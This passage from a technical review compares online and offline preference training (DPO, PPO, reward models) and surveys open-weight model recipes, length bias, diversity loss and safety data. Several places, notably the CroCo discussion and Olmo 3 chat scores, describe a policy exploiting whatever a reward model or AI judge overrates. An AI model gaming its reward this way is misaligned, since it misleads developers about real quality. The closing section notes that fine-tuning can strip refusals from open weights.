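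Online training outperformed offline training on all four datasets, both at peak performance and when the policies had moved equally far from the starting model. The gap was wide for summaries and helpful dialogue and narrower for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Unequal tuning cannot explain online training's advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

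They then tested five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of answer | Offline training on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy | Slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are poor judges of answers | Comparison of each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its answers | Little correlation |
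| The loss contrasts two answers | Fine-tuning on the winning answer alone | Online training still ahead, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The random-order test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run exactly, because the policy received the same data at the same steps. Shuffling the pairs kept every answer, but the answers no longer trained the version of the policy that had generated them, and most of the benefit disappeared. A little shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the later success of semi-online DPO.

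Offline training improved most reliably when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs written by much better policies helped little. Similarly, Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu 3 on pairs of answers far better than its own could make it worse.

Policies trained online were also bad at identifying the preferred answer in the original pairs. Their accuracy was often below 50%, compared with 60–70% for policies trained offline, yet they wrote better answers. Offline training teaches a policy to separate two given answers, which it can do while making both less likely. Online training uses answers that the policy already tends to write.

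Small differences early in an answer add to the problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one different token can lead to passages that the fixed data never contained. Training on the model's own answers can correct mistakes in those passages. Data from elsewhere can instead show the model behaviour that it would seldom produce by itself.

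### What the reward model contributes

Zhang and colleagues argue that fresh answers are only part of the explanation, because online and iterative methods also use a separate reward model. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it was trained on, but it may extract that information better than DPO does.

They relabelled HH-RLHF with a large reward model, treating its scores as the true preferences, and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model, built from the same starting model as the DPO policy, estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did. It was also better at identifying the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

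The likely reason is that the reward model is harder to overfit. It adds one layer that reduces an answer to a single number. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over every token and uses the layer that assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary. That layer has far more parameters than the reward model's added layer. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise them all, while the reward model did no better than guessing.

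They used this result to improve offline training. Their method, DP3O, replaces DPO's certain label with a probability:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's probability that the chosen answer is better, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the original label. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The policy stops widening the gap between the answers once its implicit reward gives that probability. The method needs no new answers.

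The table compares it with ordinary and iterative DPO on the larger Pythia model. The first three result columns show how often the model's answers beat the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers, averaged over the two tests.

| Training | No added label errors | 30% of labels reversed | 45% of labels reversed | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
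| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

Without added errors, DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. The reward model therefore seems to account for a large part of the advantage, and new answers for much of the rest. This is compatible with the finding by Tang and colleagues that a policy's accuracy as a judge is a weak predictor of how well it writes. They too found that the separate preference model judged answers more accurately than the policies did.

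### What theory predicts

The proof that PPO and DPO have the same best policy assumes unlimited data, perfect training and models that can represent the true preferences. Real training meets none of these conditions, and one unmet condition can favour PPO while another favours DPO.

If the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, or the policy is too simple to represent the optimal one, then PPO, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on which model falls short and how. Online DPO can outperform both others when the reward model and the policy have matching limitations. With limited data, a separate reward model has an advantage over DPO if the true reward depends on only a few features, because it can learn them from far fewer comparisons.

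Other accounts focus on answers missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* analyses the two approaches in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the possible answers. The three-answer example from Xu and colleagues, in which DPO favours an answer that nobody judged, is an extreme case of poor coverage. Nguyen and colleagues add that DPO's substitute for the KL penalty works only near the starting model.

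But coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because in the random-order test the offline policy was trained on every answer from the online run and still did worse on most datasets. The account by Nguyen and colleagues fits that result better, because it depends on whether the answers come from the current policy. It does not explain why fine-tuning on winning answers alone, which has no such penalty, also worked better online.

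### When new answers do not help

New answers are useful only if the reward model can distinguish good ones from bad. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO did far worse than ordinary DPO when 45% of labels were reversed, and it got worse with every round. The reward model had learned very little from those labels, and each round trained the policy on the reward model's mistakes. With 30% of labels reversed, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but lost to DP3O, which kept the reward model's uncertainty as probabilities.

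A weak judge causes the same problem. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, small labelling models worked better offline than online for training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Offline, they judged answers like those they had learned from, but online they had to judge new answers from a changing policy. The online results were much worse than with a dedicated reward model.

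*CroCo* (2026) reports that even a dedicated reward model did not help online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit whatever the reward model overrates.

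That explanation is reasonable, but it can't apply to every external reward model, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and saw large gains. Their tests were mostly in English, and the reward model may have been less reliable in Danish. *CroCo* also measured small gains, so its result is better evidence that online training can fail to help than that offline training is better.

In the chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer during online training because the reward model, though good, favoured length. The researchers allowed for this when they chose which version of the model to keep. Training on chat alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised it to 57.3%, with slightly higher chat scores than training on chat alone.

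### Cost and choice of method

The methods differ in how many models they need and how much new text the policy has to write.

| Method | Models needed during training | New answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy and reference model | None |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model and reward model | Two or more |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model and reward model | A group |
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model and value model | One or more |

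The last three methods do not need a reward model if a program checks the answers. Online DPO uses less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two of the answers to each prompt, however many the policy generated.

Generating new answers usually takes the most time. It took up almost all of the 60 hours of Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO run on UltraFeedback. In a smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO took about three times as long as ordinary DPO. Semi-online training can save time because some GPUs can generate the next answers while others train the model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and eight for generation.

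PPO has a reputation for being hard to tune, and the evidence supports it. When Ivison and colleagues reused slightly outdated calculations, their value model could not keep up, and training was badly unstable until they fixed the problem. DPO can also be difficult to train. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs fail suddenly, and they had to adjust the optimizer to make this rarer. On mathematics, answers could shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed frozen. On chat, training was too unstable to use when the model that generates responses was updated only every 100 steps.

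For a developer who has a fixed set of human comparisons and little computing power, DPO remains the practical choice, especially if the answers came from a recent version of the same model. DPO has also matched or beaten PPO on truthfulness and probably on following precise instructions. PPO has done better on code and reasoning, on safety data that did not match the starting model, and when a large reward model was available. Those results date from 2024 and mostly compare PPO with offline DPO. For developers who can generate new answers and judge them reliably, the 2025 results give little reason to prefer PPO and related methods to online DPO on quality alone. Generating more answers can make the model worse if the judge is unreliable.

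## What preference training does to open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took up DPO in late 2023 and have mostly used it on response pairs labelled by language models. Two releases from that autumn set the pattern: Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Both teams ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses.

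### Why open developers chose DPO and AI labels

DPO suited small teams because it was simpler to run than PPO and needed less compute. Once developers had found a learning rate that worked, anyone with a few GPUs could repeat the training, and the UltraFeedback preference dataset was free to download.

Human labels cost these teams far more than AI labels do. Vendors also usually forbid publishing the data, which makes it unsuitable for a team that wants others to reproduce its model.

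Lambert wrote that no open model had been released with its full human preference data and collection methods. That is still true, though NVIDIA has come close. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues released human labels and described how they collected them. But their experiments used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA built from a Llama model that Meta had already trained on undisclosed preference data.

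Human preferences can also reach an open model indirectly, through the models that generate its training examples. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Mistral compared two versions of a larger model as teachers for supervised fine-tuning, one with preference training and one without. The preference-trained version was always a substantially better teacher, and the benefit lasted even after the small models had their own preference training. Preference labels can therefore affect a developer's model even if nobody outside the teacher's company has seen them.

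### Recent recipes

The table compares recipes from late 2024 to 2026. "Checkable RL" means reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Model | Main stages, in order | Preference algorithm | Pairs for training the policy | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, preferences, checkable RL | DPO | About 270,000 | GPT-4o |
| Llama-Nemotron Super | SFT, instruction-following RL, preferences | Online RPO, a relative of DPO | New answers | Reward model |
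| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, preferences, mostly checkable RL | DPO | 200,000 | No judge; the larger model's answer counts as better |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, preferences, mostly checkable RL | DPO | 259,922 | Model size for some pairs, a GPT model for others |
| LFM2 | SFT, preferences, model merging | Length-normalised variants of DPO | About 700,000 | A jury of language models |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, preferences | Online DPO | New answers | Reward model |
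| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, preferences | Online DPO | New answers | Reward model |
| Jais 2 | SFT, preferences | DPO | Over 200,000 | A frontier language model |
| Nemotron 3 Super | SFT, checkable RL, software-engineering RL, preferences | RLHF | New answers | Reward model |

The pairs in these datasets come from quite different procedures. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025), the company started with about a million conversations for LFM2, a family of models small enough to run on phones. The fine-tuned model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the jury scored them along with any existing answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. When a model-written answer tied with an existing one, Liquid AI preferred the model's, to keep the data close to on-policy. Filtering left about 700,000 conversations.

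*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) presents Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To build the preference pairs, a judge model criticised the Jais model's answer and supplied a preferred one. The two answers therefore come from different models, and *More is Less* found that such pairs could let DPO learn a model's style instead of what makes an answer better. The Jais team reports that DPO improved instruction following in both English and Arabic, but gives no before-and-after figures.

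In Mistral's online DPO, the reward model estimates the probability that each of two new answers is better, and the loss uses that probability instead of a hard label. If an answer loops endlessly, Mistral automatically counts it as the loser. A fixed dataset might never contain such loops, because they depend on what the policy has started to write. *Ministral 3* reports that the online version matched human preferences significantly better than offline training.

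Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, found that a better judge does not automatically produce better preference pairs. They tried to update the pipeline behind their previous model, OLMo 2, with a newer GPT judge and newer models to write the answers. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
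| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer-writing models | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer chosen, small model's rejected | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

They suspect the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers barely differed. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the score by 2.8 points over using the better kind alone, but about two thirds of that gain came from a single reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard.

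The 2025 reports on Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 describe another approach, in which developers combined reward models trained on preferences with program-checkable rewards during reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* lists Qwen 3 among the models aligned with DPO, but *Ministral 3* describes Qwen 3's training as reinforcement learning on reasoning, followed by a general stage. Outsiders cannot tell how much human labelling went into Qwen or Gemma, because Chalkidis found no usable totals for either family.

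### Before, after or during reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with DPO before reinforcement learning. They had first tried more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from Qwen3-32B, which made their reasoning model worse. DPO improved it, using Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen responses and much weaker answers as the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then generally worked better from the DPO model than from the SFT model, though the advantage depended on the benchmark.

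Mistral and NVIDIA put the preference stage last. Reasoning models often lag in ordinary conversation, and Mistral's did after GRPO. Online DPO then substantially raised the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The 3-billion-parameter version did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but Mistral released it because people preferred it in internal tests. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes a separate preference-training stage, after reinforcement learning on checkable and software tasks, to improve instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction.

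The two kinds of training increasingly overlap. Olmo 3's final training stage mixed checkable tasks with chat prompts, for which a language model judged the responses. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions that a program could check, instruction following improved but chat ratings fell. Adding the other tasks prevented the fall. Mistral also had a language model grade general answers against a list of criteria during GRPO, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

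NVIDIA went further in October 2026 with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, which describes a separate "alignment teacher", a model trained mainly with RLHF to be good at chat. A reward model that reasons in words compares each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. The data included newly collected preferences, so at least one large developer of open models was still gathering them.

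### Measured effects of the preference stage

Olmo 3 has the clearest public record of the effects of preference training, because Ettinger and colleagues published scores after every training stage. The table covers the two 32-billion-parameter models: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons before answering. The Instruct scores are from version 3.1.

| What the test measures | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Think: SFT | DPO | RL |
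|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat ratings (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
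| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO raised chat ratings the most, by 27.5 points for Instruct and 9.5 for Think. The 7-billion-parameter versions gained 21.5 and 6.7 points. Reinforcement learning then reversed some of the gain in three of the four models. A language model judges this test, and a GPT model labelled part of Instruct's data, so some of Instruct's gain could come from learning to produce answers the judge rates highly. Think's gain can't be explained in the same way, because no judge labelled its preference pairs.

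Preference training hardly improved precise instruction following. IFEval scores moved by less than half a point in the Instruct models and fell in both Think models. The larger Think model's score fell by 1.4 or 3.3 points, depending on which of two tables in the report is right. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks each instruction then raised the scores of all four models. NVIDIA reported a similar result in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), where preference training of a 49-billion-parameter model improved every benchmark it had adopted except IFEval. A judge who compares whole answers may not notice that one breaks a word limit, which a program can check reliably.

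Preference training improved reasoning greatly in the Instruct models and modestly in the Think models, which had already learned from millions of examples to reason at length. Many of the Instruct models' gains may therefore come from learning to work through problems in more detail. NVIDIA's model also improved in areas its preference data did not target, such as mathematics and coding. NVIDIA's developers speculate that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had.

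Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that no preference dataset changed factual knowledge by more than one point, but scores on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose by about four or five points in all four Olmo models after DPO. Repeated runs of that test typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so the rise is not noise. Reinforcement learning then lowered the score in all four models, leaving two below their scores after supervised fine-tuning. MMLU rose by two to three points in the Instruct models and did not change in the Think models. A model is unlikely to learn many new facts from preference pairs and then lose them during training on mathematics and code. It seems more likely that DPO changed how readily the model recalls facts it has already learned.

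All these gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and chose the best version partly by its scores on the same benchmarks. The best dataset size also differed between benchmarks. In one experiment, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores for competition mathematics kept improving with more data.

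### Answer length

Preference training tends to make answers longer, because judges prefer longer answers and large models write them. In the unfiltered pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs built from a large and a small model. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

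This made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model with shorter answers also did better in the end, because it improved more steadily during reinforcement learning. That stage limited the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to about 8,000 tokens, and the researchers suggest that a concise model makes better use of those tokens.

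Liquid AI changed the loss instead of filtering pairs by length. The *LFM2 Technical Report* divides each answer's implicit reward by its number of tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{\hat r(x, y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\hat r(x, y_r)}{|y_r|}$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of +20, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +10. Ordinary DPO scores the chosen answer higher by 10. The new loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, which gives 0.05 for the chosen answer and 0.10 for the rejected one, so the rejected answer still scores higher. A long answer can no longer score higher just by accumulating small increases over many tokens. Dividing by length also explains why Liquid AI set $\beta$ to 5.0, when 0.1 is common. For a 200-token answer, 5.0 divided by the length is 0.025.

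### Less varied answers

Models give less varied answers after post-training, but preference training causes only part of this loss of diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

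| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only, with no SFT or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed over a third of Instruct's remaining diversity, but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little diversity left to lose because its fine-tuning examples came from just two models. But only Instruct's preference data included GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs, which could also explain some of the difference.

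Some of the lost variety was only mistakes the model no longer makes. Among correct answers alone, the drop in variety was 38% as large on basic programming problems and 83% as large on tasks with precise instructions. In story writing, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the two finished models produced about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. A reader who sees one story benefits, but someone who asks for 16 ideas gets fewer distinct ones, even though the wording varies more than before.

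In Olmo 3's competition mathematics tests, Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve a problem at least once, even with 32 attempts. Uniform answers could also make repeated attempts at a hard problem less useful, but DPO did not have that effect in these tests.

### Fewer viewpoints

Preference training can make a model almost always take a side that only a small majority of labellers prefer. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer answers that take one side of a question and 45% prefer the other. Under Bradley-Terry, the two sides' scores differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The best policy under the objective that PPO and DPO share multiplies the reference model's odds of taking the majority's side by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. A model that started evenly divided would then take that side 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 98% of the time with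 $\beta = 0.05$.

A default view is less of a problem if users can get another one by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether users can still do this after post-training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

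All three methods made the trained side dominant, which the researchers call default collapse. The collapse also appeared on topics absent from the training data and in free-form answers. Before training, the models were very good at taking the other side when told to, but they became worse at it. They lost more of this ability with more training steps or a weaker KL penalty. The ability lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it.

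On questions where the models could not be steered, they usually also failed when Dierking and colleagues asked which of two answers expressed the opposing view, so stubbornness does not explain most of the steering failures. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models to recognise both views. Recognition and steering on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their default side. Some of the recovery may come from practice with the wording, which was similar in the recognition and steering prompts. Anyone with the weights could try this repair, whereas users of a closed model depend on its developer.

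They also propose preventing the collapse during training. The developer sets a target $q$ for how often each view should appear, and a second penalty charges the policy for missing it. In theory, the share of answers expressing view $s$ then becomes

$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share without the new penalty and $a$, between 0 and 1, grows with its strength. If ordinary training would give an 88–12 split and the target is even, $a = 0.5$ gives about 73–27. The method moved models towards their targets in two small experiments. Somebody still has to choose the target, which is a political decision as much as a technical one.

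These experiments deliberately pushed models towards one side, and Dierking and colleagues caution that the results do not describe deployed models, whose training combines many aims. Olmo 3 was trained with a real recipe, and its Think model lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial issues. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to fine-tuning on answers from two models, so changing the preference data alone would not have prevented it. Think's answers still contradicted one another, which could mean that it kept several views or only that it was inconsistent.

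### Safety in public weights

Safety prompts made up a larger share of Olmo 3's preference data than of its fine-tuning data. For Instruct, the shares were about 10% and 5%. Even so, DPO lowered the larger Instruct model's safety score from 92.1 to 88.9 and left the smaller one's almost unchanged. One possible reason is that many preference pairs were built by preferring the answer from the larger of two models, without checking whether it was safer.

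Safety scores can also change without any new safety data. When Ettinger and colleagues tripled the length of reinforcement learning for the larger Think model, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A developer therefore needs to test safety after every training stage, including those that aren't meant to affect it.

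Later fine-tuning can weaken an open-weight model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safety data still protects people who use the model as released, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about mixing medicines, but it offers much less protection against someone determined to misuse the model. The data is more useful if the developer publishes it, as the Olmo team did, because companies that adapt the model can mix it into their own training and repeat the safety tests.

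Critics of open release argue that refusals make a model look safer than it is, and that a developer should decide whether to publish the weights based on what the model could do without them. Developers reply that safety does not depend on the weights alone. Meta released Llama 3 with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. The Jais team combines safety fine-tuning with safety instructions in the prompt, and argues that open weights support research and give Arabic speakers better access to AI. But anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the screening and change the prompt, so screening and prompt instructions address the critics' concern only if the operator keeps them in place.

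Safety data still has value under both sides' arguments, but both affect how to choose it. People intent on misuse have a reason to remove the safety training, while needless refusals affect the people who leave it in place. This strengthens the case for including borderline prompts with helpful answers in an open-weight model's safety data.
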